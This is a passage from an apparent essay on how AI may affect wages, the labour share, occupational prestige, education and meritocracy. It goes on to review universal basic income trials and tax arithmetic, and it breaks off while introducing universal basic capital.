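The American graduate premium has barely moved. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, full-time workers whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree earned a median of 1,543 dollars a week in 2024, compared with 930 for those who had only finished high school. That is a premium of 66 per cent, down from 68 per cent in 2022, and it continues the flattening that began around 2000.

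The labour share has fallen more clearly. The same agency put it at 53.8 per cent for American businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. But it had been falling for about 25 years, so most of the decline happened before AI could have caused it.

AI could lower labour's share of income even without replacing any workers. The economist Paul Krugman argues in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026) that spending on data centres is crowding out other investment, especially in housing and manufacturing. A data centre is very expensive and employs very few people, while the same money spent on a factory or an office building would create many more jobs. Demand for labour is therefore lower than it would otherwise be. Krugman expects slower wage growth, and possibly falling real wages, but probably not mass unemployment.

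The effect depends on how much other investment the data centres replace. If foreign savers paid for them, Americans could keep building houses and factories. Building a data centre also takes many electricians and construction workers, though only for a few years. If cheap AI made other workers more productive, employers might want more of them.

Companies can also take a larger share of income by raising prices. According to Lichtenberg, profits reached 15.2 per cent of the value added by American non-financial companies in the second quarter of 2026, close to the highest level since the Second World War. Morgan Stanley's Michael Gapen attributed the jump to higher prices while costs barely changed. Krugman thinks the main source of growing American inequality shifted around 2000 from a widening gap in pay to a small group getting richer from what it owns. A falling labour share is therefore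 consistent with AI displacing workers, but also with a trend that was well under way before ChatGPT.

### Well-paid workers who own shares

Many of the people whose jobs are most exposed to AI already own a good deal of capital. Morgan Stanley estimates that the top fifth of American earners hold 87 per cent of the shares and mutual funds that households own.

| | Yearly income from work | Value of shares and funds | Ratio |
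|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth of earners | $8.3 trillion | $49.8 trillion | 6.0 |
| Bottom two fifths | $1.8 trillion | $1.7 trillion | 0.9 |

The bank estimates that a household in the top fifth could make up for a 1 per cent loss of pay if its investments rose by 4 per cent. That rise would be worth about 24 per cent of a year's pay, so the bank presumably assumes that people spend only a small part of what they gain from shares. On the same assumption, households in the bottom two fifths would need their investments to rise by about 25 per cent.

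Shares in AI companies partly insure a well-paid lawyer or programmer against automation. If those companies succeed in automating the work, pay may fall, but their shares should rise. People with high cognitive ability earn more on average, so they are more likely to own these shares. Their income could come to depend less on their ability while they stayed near the top of the income distribution.

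But these averages cover very unequal groups. Households over 55 hold 79 per cent of the shares and funds, so a 25-year-old programmer with student debt may have a good salary but no investments to fall back on. The insurance would also fail if AI lowered pay while AI investors lost money, for instance because competition between AI companies kept the price of AI close to the cost of providing it.

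### Measuring ability directly

None of these studies measured cognitive ability. ADP's records contain age and occupation, the IESE data contain seniority, and the Beijing advertisements list how much schooling employers wanted. None of these measures is a safe substitute, because since the 1980s the pay of graduates and of people with high cognitive ability has sometimes moved in opposite directions.

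Researchers in Norway and Finland already have most of the data a better study would need, because they have linked men's conscription test scores to their earnings. They could group these men by how exposed their jobs were to AI in 2022, then estimate the ability premium in each group before and after that year. If the premium fell from 10 to 6 per cent for men who had been in exposed jobs and from 10 to 9 per cent for the others, the extra fall of 3 percentage points would be an estimate of AI's effect on the premium.

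The study would have to keep each man in his original group, because men who lost an exposed job might move to an unexposed one. It would also have to include men with no earnings, or it would miss those AI had put out of work. A survey of AI use like the Danish one could show whether the premium fell fastest where people actually used AI. Norwegian tax records cover wealth as well as income, so the same study could test whether capital was replacing ability as the main source of high incomes. It would provide little evidence about women at first, because Norway extended conscription only to women born from 1997 onwards, but the oldest of them are now 29 and well into their working lives.

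## Esteem, education and careers when ability pays less

Income and wealth are only part of economic status. A job also gives a person some standing with others, and that standing could outlast the pay or disappear with it.

### How prestige relates to pay and schooling

In 1947, American interviewers asked nearly 3,000 people to rate the standing of 90 occupations, from excellent to poor. Later surveys in many countries have produced much the same order, with judges and doctors near the top and street sweepers near the bottom.

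The sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan showed in 1961 that pay and schooling predict most of an occupation's rating. For 45 occupations, his formula was roughly

*P* = 0.6*I* + 0.55*E* − 6.

*P* is the percentage of raters who called the job excellent or good, *I* is the percentage of men in the job who earned at least 3,500 dollars a year, and *E* is the percentage of men in the job who had finished high school. The formula accounts for about 83 per cent of the variation in prestige.

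Lawyers and railway conductors had the same income score, 76, but 89 per cent of raters thought highly of the law and only 38 per cent thought highly of the conductor's job. Differences in schooling explain about two thirds of that gap. Church ministers were the main exception. The formula predicts a rating of 53 for them, because only 21 per cent earned 3,500 dollars or more, but their actual rating was 87.

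If lawyers' income score fell to that of ministers, the formula would put their prestige 33 points lower. But the formula compares different occupations at a single point in time, so it can't show whether a job loses respect when its pay falls. It also can't rank people who live on dividends, because owning shares is not an occupation.

Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of Work*, asked 62 Chinese students to imagine the job they were most likely to do and rate its social status from 1 to 10. Being senior in the organisation raised the rating by about 1.3 points, and being highly competent raised it by about 1 point. Raising the risk of dismissal within a year from 5 to 50 per cent made the students feel more threatened but did not significantly change their status ratings. In a further experiment, status ratings first rose as AI did more of the work, then fell. They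 began to fall earlier for complex thinking jobs than for routine office jobs, though the complex jobs still rated higher. These results come from a small number of students rating imagined jobs, but they suggest that people respect a job more when AI helps with it and less when AI does most of it.

Esteem depends partly on rank, and making everyone richer doesn't create more of it. If everyone's income rises tenfold, the person in fortieth place is still fortieth. Shorter working hours might give people more time to compete for rank. Having many fields to compete in eases this competition, since a mediocre lawyer can be the best baker in the village. People can also respect someone without ranking them, as when a patient is grateful to a nurse.

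### Where esteem could go

If ability no longer brought high pay, esteem might go to the owners of capital, as it did in eighteenth-century England. Landowners who lived on rents had higher standing there than merchants and lawyers, many of whom bought land to raise their own. But rich people often try to gain respect by paying for other people's achievements. Alfred Nobel made a fortune from explosives, and people now honour his name mainly because of the scientists and writers who win the prizes. Owners of capital could do the same after AGI, as long as people still admired some human achievements.

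Esteem might instead move to work that people want other people to do. Restrepo suggests that hospitality, live performance and entertainment could remain human work. Performance already brings great esteem, but only to a few stars. Care work is harder to predict. Nurses rank first in Gallup's poll on the honesty of professions almost every year, but home carers and childcare workers have low occupational prestige. Their jobs also pay little and require little schooling, so by Duncan's formula their prestige would rise if their pay did.

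Esteem could instead stay with ability, and chess is the usual example. Computers have long beaten the best players, yet Gukesh Dommaraju's home state in India gave him 50 million rupees when he became world champion at 18 in 2024. The board game Go is a less encouraging example. Lee Sedol, one of its greatest players, lost to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later, saying that even the top human player could no longer be the best.

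Chess spectators also wanted a contest between people, which machines could not supply more cheaply. Employers needed only the answers from mental arithmetic, and machines could supply those. "Computer" was once a job title for people who did sums. There is still a world cup for mental calculation, but few people could name a winner.

Physical strength is a similar case to arithmetic. *Three More Thoughts on AI* (Bruenig, 2026) points out that industrial machines reduced the economic value of being strong or fast. People still admire weightlifters and sprinters, but an ordinary man gains little status from being stronger than 90% of people. The same could happen to cognitive ability, with a few champions becoming famous and other clever people receiving little esteem.

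### Mathematicians in 2026

Mathematics is partly like chess and partly like mental arithmetic. People need theorems, but many mathematicians do the work because they like solving hard problems and admire others who can. In 2026, AI began to solve well-known open problems.

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 people from nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. About 85 per cent were graduate students and the rest were postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate). Of those surveyed, 69.9 per cent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, reports from the same survey that only 9 per cent said their chance had risen, 76 per cent expected AI to make a permanent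 academic job harder to get, and 77 per cent felt less motivated to do research.

The three mathematicians call their survey an informal temperature check. They asked colleagues to forward it to their departments, and it also spread by word of mouth and in group chats. Nobody knows how many people saw it and didn't respond, and the most worried may have been the most likely to answer. About 186 respondents said their chance had fallen. If 1,000 people saw the survey, the true share among them could be anywhere from 19 per cent, if none of the non-respondents felt that way, to 92 per cent, if all of them did.

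The question also covered only the direction of change, so someone whose chance had slipped from 90 to 85 per cent counts the same as someone who had given up. It did not cover the cause, and career hopes can fall for reasons other than AI. *Before the Exodus?* found such a fall among 916 young biomedical scientists after the American government changed science funding in early 2025. Barely half thought they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from how they recalled feeling six months earlier. Most of the mathematicians were in the United States too. Still, the survey is good evidence that many young mathematicians were discouraged, and their comments make AI a likely reason.

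Other mathematicians were more cheerful. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on interviews with more than 20 in Philadelphia that summer, from new graduate students to famous professors. The reporter was surprised by how many were optimistic, but AI had solved fewer problems by then. Even the survey is dated, because almost everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 open problems.

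In written comments, some respondents worried about more than money. One had published proofs that AI found and thought they looked good on a CV, but was not proud of them. Another felt insulted when professors handed over AI-generated proofs to check, because it turned a collaborator into a "machine checker". A third feared losing credit for unaided work, since people now assume that everyone uses AI. A few were relaxed, including one who wrote, "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine."

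Credit is much harder to assign in mathematics than in chess. Chess organisers can search players for phones, but a published proof does not show who did the thinking. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want universities to rely less on papers when they hire and more on talks, discussion, mentoring and oral examinations. They hope the profession will come to value understanding and communication above being first to a result. Their plan would keep esteem tied to ability by testing people without AI, but it would not by itself persuade anyone to pay for mathematicians. One respondent pointed out that a university could compare $2,000 of AI use for a professor with $40,000 a year for a postdoc.

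### Reasons to study

Suppose a degree costs 90,000 in fees and lost pay and then adds 10,000 a year to the graduate's earnings. Ignoring interest, it pays for itself in nine years. If AI removed the extra earnings after five years, the graduate would end up 40,000 worse off than if they had gone straight to work. But if AI had also taken the jobs open to school leavers, the graduate would have given up less pay by studying. The financial case for a degree therefore depends on how AI affects the alternatives as well as graduate pay.

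Prospects' *AI and Early Careers* (2026), a British study with the Institute of Student Employers, found that many young people were at least considering changing their career plans because of AI. But most employers expected entry-level hiring to stay stable for the next three years. Students who wait for a clear signal from employers may get it too late to change their plans.

Schools could make the problem worse. *Training for Obsolescence?* (Peterson, 2025) models an education trap in which AI makes some skills easier to teach while lowering what employers will pay for them. A school planner sees that AI improves lessons now but does not foresee its effect on wages, and so gives too much time to those skills. Peterson proves that the gap between this planner's choices and those of a planner who foresees both effects widens as AI spreads.

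A made-up example shows why. A school has 100 hours to divide between programming and client work. What students learn in each subject grows with the square root of the hours, so the first hours teach the most. The two skills are equally valuable at first, so the school would split the time evenly. Then AI tutors double what students learn in any given number of programming hours. At today's pay, the best choice becomes 80 hours of programming and 20 of client work. The table shows what happens if programming skill has lost value by the time the students graduate.

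| Value of programming skill at graduation (today = 1) | Best number of hours on programming | Value lost by spending 80 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 20 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 4 | 39% |

The trap exists only if the skills that AI teaches well are also the ones it will replace. Peterson tested this with a pilot survey in which 20 educators rated how much AI would help to teach various skills. A language model then ranked the same skills by how easily AI could replace them at work over the next five to ten years. The two rankings agreed moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.377. Ignoring ties, they put about 69 of every 100 pairs of skills in the same order. This is weak evidence because it compares educators' guesses with a language model's, and both may reflect the same assumption that AI is good at anything with clear rules and checkable answers.

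Planners could also train too few people, as hospitals would have done with radiologists if they had taken Hinton's advice in 2016. Under full AGI, even a planner with perfect foresight might find no skill that paid enough to justify years of study.

People also study for reasons other than pay. Peterson cites research linking schooling to better health, more stable families and more trust in other people. Some of these benefits may come from the higher income that schooling brings, and would shrink if that income did. Others probably come from the learning itself. Peterson worries particularly about persistence, which students build by struggling with hard problems and could lose if AI removes the struggle. One of the mathematicians said that each time they let AI explain an argument in a paper, working through the next one alone became harder.

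Without the pay motive, how much people learn would depend more on their curiosity. Bruenig expects people who enjoy learning to use AI as a patient tutor and become better educated, while people who need coaxing use it to avoid learning. Economic incentives now help coax them, so if ability earned nothing extra, gaps in knowledge could be wider than they are today, even if incomes were equal.

### Whether ability deserves a reward

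Bruenig questions the common belief that able people deserve their higher pay, because the traits that make someone productive depend on the technology of the time. Strength once mattered a great deal, intelligence matters now, and perhaps neither will later. Nobody earns the luck of being born when their talents are in demand, so Bruenig thinks it is a mistake to treat high pay as a sign of a better person.

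AGI would defeat the argument that people deserve a reward for what they contribute. A defender of merit could accept the points above and still make this argument, since a surgeon who saves a life has done something valuable even if a robot could have done it fifty years later. But if a machine would have produced the same result anyway, the able person adds little and has little claim to extra pay. The machine's owner would not have a better claim on these grounds, especially if they inherited it.

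Tom De Luca's *The Coming Hyper-Meritocracy* (Commonweal, 2026) predicts that AI will, for now, strengthen the belief in merit, which is elites' favourite justification for inequality, and that it will provoke a new kind of populist revolt. A stronger belief in merit is plausible while a few highly able people earn fortunes by building AI, but the belief would be harder to sustain once AI could do their work too.

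The best defence of meritocracy is that selection by ability replaced a worse way of filling jobs, not that people deserve the jobs they get. *Cognitive gene enhancements and the capitalist meritocracy* explains that meritocracy began as a revolt against aristocrats who gave jobs to their relatives, though it calls today's meritocracy oppressive because people who rank low come to blame themselves. Exams have also protected outsiders from prejudice. In the 1920s, Harvard's president, Lawrence Lowell, thought too many Jewish students were getting in on their exam results, and the university began to give more weight to "character".

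One can keep this protection without believing that clever people deserve more. *Meritocracy* (2025), a defence of the ideal in an American social science journal, divides it into hiring by merit, equality of opportunity and fair reward. A society could hire by merit and then tax high pay heavily. *How Meritocracy Became Self-Defeating* (2025), from the same issue, is much more critical of meritocracy but also accepts the case against the aristocracies it replaced.

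AGI would weaken this protection by reducing what employers lose through favouritism. Suppose the best applicant for a job would produce 100 units a day and the owner's nephew 50. By hiring the nephew, the owner loses half the output. If an AI produces 150 units whoever has the job, the owner loses nothing by hiring him. Jobs that still brought income or respect could then go to friends and family, and an applicant with no connections could no longer get one by being better. Organisations that wanted to prevent this might have to choose by lottery, as courts do with jurors.

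### Being needed

Work has given people the sense that their efforts improve other people's lives. Restrepo ends with the loss of this sense, which money would not replace. After AGI, Restrepo writes, "we would not be missed" if half of all workers stopped working, whereas today the economy would collapse.

The economy depends on workers as a group, but it would be almost unaffected if any one of them stopped working today. Most people feel needed because particular colleagues, customers or relatives rely on them. AGI would leave some of those ties alone, such as a child's need for a parent or a choir's need for its only bass. But it would cut many of the ties that people have through work, and not everyone has enough others.

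Studies of unemployment suggest how much this could hurt. When the only factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, researchers found that people borrowed fewer library books than before, even though they had whole days free. They were also poor, so it is hard to say how much of their apathy came from having nothing useful to do. Using German data, Clemens Hetschko and two colleagues later found that long-term unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired, probably because nobody expects a pensioner to have a job. Some of the misery of unemployment therefore comes from failing to do what others do, and that part might fade if hardly anyone worked. But people might still want to be useful, and those who had never worked could not look back on having been needed, as pensioners can.

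## Universal basic income, from the 1960s to 2026

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. After AGI, it would give people an income whether or not anyone wanted to pay for their work. People have proposed it as an answer to automation since at least 1964, when Meade described his social dividend.

### From cybernation to AI

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of American academics, activists and businessmen, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about nuclear weapons, civil rights and "cybernation", meaning the use of computers to run self-regulating machines. The signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the car worker James Boggs. They argued that most people could buy things only because they had jobs, and that machines would soon produce almost everything with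 little human help. People without pay would then go short of goods that idle factories could easily have made. The committee wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income "as a matter of right".

A White House lawyer replied that the president had already declared war on poverty and had asked Congress for a commission on technological change. Like Wiener, the committee was badly wrong about the timing. It thought the official unemployment figures hid a much larger and growing problem, but unemployment soon fell.

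AI has revived the argument that a UBI is needed to sustain consumer spending. According to *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026), the futurist Martin Ford thinks that if jobs stop putting money in consumers' hands, something else will have to. This argument is weaker than it seems, because the owners of the machines would receive the money that workers used to earn and could spend it on yachts or more data centres. The better reason for a UBI is that people without capital could go hungry even while the economy kept growing.

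The American government never adopted the committee's plan, but it tested a negative income tax, which economists as far apart as James Tobin and Milton Friedman supported. Suppose the government guarantees a family 10,000 dollars a year and reduces the payment by 50 cents for each dollar the family earns. A family that earns 8,000 then receives 6,000, for a total of 14,000. A UBI of 10,000 with a 50 per cent tax on earnings would leave it with the same amount.

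Between 1968 and 1978, researchers tested a negative income tax on low-income families in New Jersey and Pennsylvania; rural North Carolina and Iowa; Seattle and Denver; and Gary, Indiana (Moffitt, 1981, *The negative income tax*). Canada ran a similar experiment in Manitoba. Most of the attention went to whether people worked less. *The Negative Income Tax experiments of the 1970s* (2024) criticizes this focus, because working less was only a possible side effect and the purpose was to make poor people better off.

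For decades, most economists thought the payments had reduced work only slightly. *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments?* (Riddell and Riddell, 2025) reaches a different conclusion, using recovered paper records from Manitoba and the full New Jersey sample. Among two-parent families in those two places, the share of women in work fell by 17 to 26 per cent and women's hours fell by 32 to 36 per cent. Men in Denver, Manitoba and Pennsylvania reduced their work by 6 to 10 per cent. The paper sets aside the results from Gary and Seattle, where the families who received payments differed from the start from those who did not.

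Later researchers also found benefits that earlier ones had missed. Women in Manitoba who received payments were happier with their marriages and went out more. The early finding that payments broke up marriages, which did a lot of political harm to the idea of a basic income, came entirely from Seattle. *Welfare versus Work under a Negative Income Tax* (Riddell and Riddell, 2024) found that single mothers, unlike wives, worked more in Denver and Manitoba, presumably because ordinary welfare had taken away more of what they earned.

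### Proposals in 2026

*Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) collects some of the statements by heads of AI companies who now expect that governments may have to pay people an income. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour, a large part of the workforce will probably need long-term income support, such as a UBI. He suggested paying for it by taxing the relevant companies or raising capital gains tax. *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* (Hogg, 2026) reports that, for milder disruption, he proposed insurance for people who have to take a worse-paid job and tax incentives for employers who keep their staff.

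Elon Musk goes further and predicts a "universal high income" that will make saving unnecessary. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who once helped fund a large trial of cash payments, said in May 2026 that fixed payments alone would not be enough. He now prefers giving people a share in AI's output or in the companies that produce it. These statements are a useful sign of what the executives expect, but promising future payments costs their companies nothing today.

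The idea has also reached election campaigns. James Talarico, who ran for the US Senate in Texas, promised an "AI dividend" from the profits of AI companies. He argued that the companies had used everyone's ideas and owed everyone "royalty checks" (Knight, 2026, *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center*). After the November elections, *Universal Basic Income Could Worsen Inflation and Reduce Employment* (Corinth and Bandoch, 2026) urged the new Democratic Congress to reject a UBI in favour of training, apprenticeships and stronger incentives to work.

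Some proposals are not universal. Mureithi (2026), in *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation*, describes an "automation dividend", which would tax part of the productivity gains from AI to support the workers AI displaces. Officials would have to decide which workers had been displaced. That would be hard if firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing anyone, as American payroll records suggest they have done so far.

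Taiwan has come closer than most countries to universal cash. It paid every resident 6,000 Taiwan dollars in 2023 and 10,000 (a little over 300 US dollars) in 2025. In July 2026 a bill for another 10,000 was in committee, according to *Taiwan is considering more universal cash. It should be permanent* (Prochazka, 2026). The bill's sponsors wanted to compensate people for inflation, not for AI. These are one-off payments, and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) notes that no country has a permanent programme that counts as a UBI.

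### What the main trials found

| | United States (OpenResearch) | Finland | Kenya (GiveDirectly) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who received money | 1,000 people aged 21 to 40 on low incomes | 2,000 unemployed people | About 23,000 adults in 195 villages |
| Payment | $1,000 a month for three years | €560 a month for two years | $0.75 a day for 12 years or for 2 years, or about $500 at once |
| Comparison group | 2,000 similar people who received $50 a month | Unemployed people on ordinary benefits | 100 villages without payments |

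Altman helped to fund the American trial (Richardson, 2024, *Sam Altman-Funded Universal Basic Income Experiment*). The payments raised the average household's income by about 40 per cent. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group and were 3.9 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much. For each dollar a household received, it earned about 29 cents less, so it was about 71 cents better off.

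Recipients spent most of the money, largely on everyday goods and services, and used most of the time they gained for leisure. They did not find better jobs. They reported greater well-being in the first year, but by the second year it had returned to the comparison group's level.

Finland tested a basic income that replaced an unemployment benefit of about the same size, so people without work had no extra money to spend, but they could keep the whole payment if they found a job. For someone who took a job at 2,000 euros a month, the share of pay lost to taxes and reduced benefits fell from 66 to 43 per cent. Even so, *Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2021) found that in the first year the comparison group worked 49 days and recipients worked only 1.5 days more, a difference that could be due to chance. In the second year recipients worked 6.6 days more than the comparison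 group, but the government had meanwhile tightened the rules for ordinary benefits, which affected the two groups differently.

*Partial basic income has positive and no heterogenous effects on mental health* (Hiilamo and Oberndorfer, 2025) found that poor mental health was 8 percentage points less common among the Finnish recipients. Gratitude for a payment may make people report better mental health, but prescription records also suggest an improvement. *Health effects of cash transfers* (Hämäläinen, Simanainen and Verho, 2025) found that the use of psychiatric drugs fell by 8 to 11 per cent. *Lessons from the Finnish Basic Income Experiment* reports that the benefits largely faded after the payments stopped.

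The Kenyan trial is the only one of the three that paid every adult in a community. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues surveyed the villages after about two years (*Universal Basic Income*, 2023). In villages promised payments for 12 years, the number of non-farm businesses had grown by 25 per cent and their net revenues had nearly doubled. People worked as much in total as before, but moved from farm wage labour to self-employment. They consumed about 5 per cent more, mostly food, and fewer were depressed. Businesses grew less in villages where people knew the payments would stop after two years, although people there had received about as much money by then. Two of the researchers are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly, the charity that made the payments.

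Advocates and critics both draw on many smaller American pilots. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026) reports that, across 30 randomised trials, the payments raised the share of people in work by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) concludes that cash strengthens employment. That is too confident, since the OpenResearch trial was much larger than most and found the opposite.

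### Why trials say little about a world without wages

All these recipients lived in economies where most people could earn a living. In the American trial, the payment made up just under 30 per cent of an average household's total income. After AGI, it could be a household's only income. Someone living on only 1,000 dollars a month would be below the American poverty line, and the trial could not show how people would live on that for the rest of their lives.

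The trials mostly measured whether people worked less. That matters a lot now, because the economy needs their work and their taxes, but it would hardly matter if machines could do the work. Evidence on whether a UBI reduces employment or helps people find jobs or start businesses is therefore a poor argument for or against having one after AGI. The Kenyan shopkeepers did well partly because their neighbours had more money to spend and no machine could run the shop for less.

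Outside donors paid for the Kenyan trial, so nobody in the villages was taxed to fund it. A national UBI would have to take the money from people in the same economy, who might object, move abroad or invest less, and no trial has tested how they would respond.

The results on well-being are just as hard to apply to an economy where hardly anyone has a job, because being without one might feel different there. The results on spending are a safer guide, since people would still need food and housing.

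### How high the tax would have to be

The effect on inequality is easier to work out. Suppose the government takes a share *t* of everyone's income and pays the proceeds back in equal amounts. If average income is *m*, someone with an income of *y* ends up with

(1 − *t*)*y* + *tm*.

Average income stays at *m*, because the government pays out everything it collects. The tax multiplies the income gap between any two people by (1 − *t*), and the payment doesn't change that gap, because everyone receives the same *tm*. The Gini coefficient is half the average gap between two people picked at random, divided by average income, so the tax and payment together multiply it by (1 − *t*).

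If income became as unequal as American wealth is now, with a Gini coefficient of 0.75, a 44 per cent tax would bring the coefficient down to 0.42, the present figure for American incomes before redistribution. Everyone would receive 44 per cent of average income, so nobody would have less than that. Reaching 0.42 from Trammell and Patel's illustrative figure of 0.95 would require a 56 per cent tax.

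This would not change the correlation between ability and income, because the tax narrows all gaps by the same proportion and leaves everyone in the same order. Able people would be just as likely as before to have higher incomes, but their income advantage would be smaller.

The formula leaves out several things that would raise the rate or lower the payment. Governments also have to pay for schools, courts and defence. If these took a fifth of all income, the 44 per cent rate would rise to 55 per cent and the 56 per cent rate to 65 per cent. Some people would hide income. If everyone hid a quarter of theirs, the official rate would have to be 59 per cent to collect 44 per cent of all income, and higher still if the rich hid more than others.

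High taxes might also slow growth. Suppose the economy would grow by 10 per cent a year with a 30 per cent tax but only 8 per cent with a 44 per cent tax. The higher tax would fund a larger basic income at first, but after about 21 years the lower tax would fund a larger one because the economy would have grown more. Inequality would still be lower under the higher tax, so voters would have to decide whether they preferred that to a larger payment.

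### Does an equal payment change inequality by itself?

Growiec and colleagues claim that a UBI alone is neutral for inequality, because adding the same amount to everyone's income does not change the spread of incomes. This is true of absolute gaps but not of ratios. If one person has 20 and another has 180, giving each of them 10 leaves the gap at 160 but reduces the richer person's income from 9 times the poorer person's to about 6.3 times.

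The Gini coefficient also falls, because it is a relative measure. An equal payment of *b* from outside the economy multiplies it by *m*/(*m* + *b*), where *m* is average income before the payment. Growiec and colleagues concede in a footnote that the Gini would be "slightly affected", but a payment as large as average income would halve it. Their claim fails even for their own measure, which divides each person's income by the average before calculating the spread.

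They are right that the important question is who pays. In the table, the person with 20 is a worker, the person with 180 lives on capital, and each receives 10. With only two people, the Gini coefficient can't exceed 0.5.

| Who pays for it | Worker | Owner | Gap | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 20 | 180 | 160 | 0.40 |
| Someone outside the economy | 30 | 190 | 160 | 0.36 |
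| Both, 10 each | 20 | 180 | 160 | 0.40 |
| Both, through a 10% tax on income | 28 | 172 | 144 | 0.36 |
| Only the owner | 30 | 170 | 140 | 0.35 |
| Only the worker | 10 | 190 | 180 | 0.45 |

The same payment can lower inequality, leave it unchanged or raise it. The last row is an extreme case, but countries that rely on taxing wages would move towards it if they funded a UBI from those taxes and taxed capital lightly.

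### Keeping up with growth

A fixed payment that seems generous at first can soon become small in a fast-growing economy. If average income grows by 10 per cent a year, the payment halves relative to average income in about seven years. At 2 per cent growth, this would take 35 years. The next table starts with the 44 per cent tax and a pre-tax Gini coefficient of 0.75. It assumes that the government cuts the tax each year to the rate that just covers the fixed payment.

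| Years | Payment as a share of average income | Gini coefficient after tax and payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 0.42 |
| 7 | 23% | 0.58 |
| 15 | 11% | 0.67 |
| 30 | 3% | 0.73 |

Someone living on the payment could buy as much as before if prices stayed the same, but they would fall further behind in competing for things that remain scarce, such as a house in a pleasant place. Indexing the payment to prices would protect them only against inflation. To keep inequality down, the government would have to link the payment to average income or to income from capital.

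While capital's share of income was still rising, a payment linked to capital income would grow faster than one linked to average income. Once nearly all income came from capital, the two would grow at the same rate. Either payment would fall in a slump, so the government would need reserves. Growiec and colleagues also expect capital owners to lobby against indexing. A slower rise in the payment might attract little attention in any one year, but the table shows how large the shortfall would become over time.

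### Cost, work and dependence

The most common objection to a UBI is its cost. A UBI large enough to live on would cost about twice as much as all existing American cash and benefit programmes, according to research that Riddell and Riddell cite. But this overstates how much money would move between people, because most people would both pay the tax and receive the payment. In the two-person example, the 10 per cent tax collects 20, but only 8 moves from the owner to the worker. The tax rates would still be high, which could discourage work and investment.

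AGI could make a UBI much easier to afford. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would now take about a tenth of the country's output, but only a hundredth if output grew tenfold. If many people lost their jobs before the economy had grown much, a UBI would still be hard to afford, and support limited to people with low incomes might be more realistic.

Corinth also warns of inflation. A payment that the government funded by borrowing or creating money could raise prices, but one funded by taxes mostly moves spending from some people to others. In the Kenyan villages, the researchers found no clear rise in consumer prices, though they could not rule one out. Land values did rise. After AGI, factories could meet extra demand for most goods, but landlords might take part of the payment through higher rents.

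The objection about work is strongest while people's work is still needed. If a large UBI arrived when machines could do office work but not nursing, some nurses might leave just as their work was becoming more valuable. Hospitals could raise pay to keep them, but that would make care more expensive. A government could reduce this problem by starting with a small payment and raising it as machines took over more work. It would have to judge the pace correctly, and people who had already lost their jobs might need more than the small payment.

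A harder problem is that people would depend on whoever controlled the payment. A worker who falls out with an employer can look for another one, and workers can strike together. Someone who lives on a UBI has only one source of income and no labour to withhold. Governments do cancel or cut such programmes. As Riddell and Riddell note, Ontario cancelled its basic income trial after a change of government, and in 2023 Italy replaced its "Citizen's Income" with a less generous and more restrictive scheme.

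Because a UBI goes to everyone, cutting it would anger many voters, which should make it safer than a benefit only for the poor. A constitutional right to the payment would also help. But both protections work only if the government still fears losing elections and obeys the courts. Equal shares in capital might be harder to take away, though they also depend on the law.

People in poorer countries would have even less control, because they cannot vote in the countries where most of the profits from AI would arise. Mureithi points out in the automation dividend article that Kenya, India, Nigeria and the Philippines have many workers in call centres and other outsourced services that AI could replace. These workers would need an international scheme.

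### Money and standing

Even a generous and secure payment would not give people the standing they now get from work, because everyone would receive it regardless of what they had done. But for the same reason, nobody would have to prove that they were poor or unfit for work, and nobody could look down on a neighbour for receiving it. In Finland, recipients' mental health improved while the payments lasted, even though few of them found work, so at least some of the distress of unemployment can be relieved without a job.

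The 1964 committee hoped that people with a secure income would turn to teaching, learning and other activities the market did not reward. The American trial gives little support to that hope. Vivalt and colleagues found no noticeable increase in the time recipients spent on childcare, exercise or improving themselves, though younger recipients may have studied more. But recipients had gained only an hour or two of free time a week, and the people around them still judged one another partly by their jobs. If people had whole weeks free and no career to return to, they might put more effort into a choir, a sports club or caring for a neighbour, and others might come to respect them for it.

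## Shared ownership of capital and taxes on it

A basic income would leave the machines with their present owners and distribute part of the income from them to everyone. Universal basic capital (UBC) would give each person an equal share in productive assets and their returns. Either could keep people out of poverty after AGI, but they differ in who controls the machines, who bears the losses and how easily a later government could end the arrangement.

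### Coupons and oil funds

In 1964, Meade had suggested both wider private ownership and a public fund. In *A Future for Socialism* (1994), the American economist John Roemer worked out how equal ownership might survive in a market economy. The government would give every adult the same number of coupons, which they could spend only on shares in mutual funds. The funds would hold shares in companies, and all these shares would be priced in coupons instead of money. Anyone who distrusted one fund could switch to another, so prices would still show which companies investors trusted. Shareholders would receive dividends in ordinary money, but they couldn't sell their shares for cash, and the shares would go back to the government when they died.

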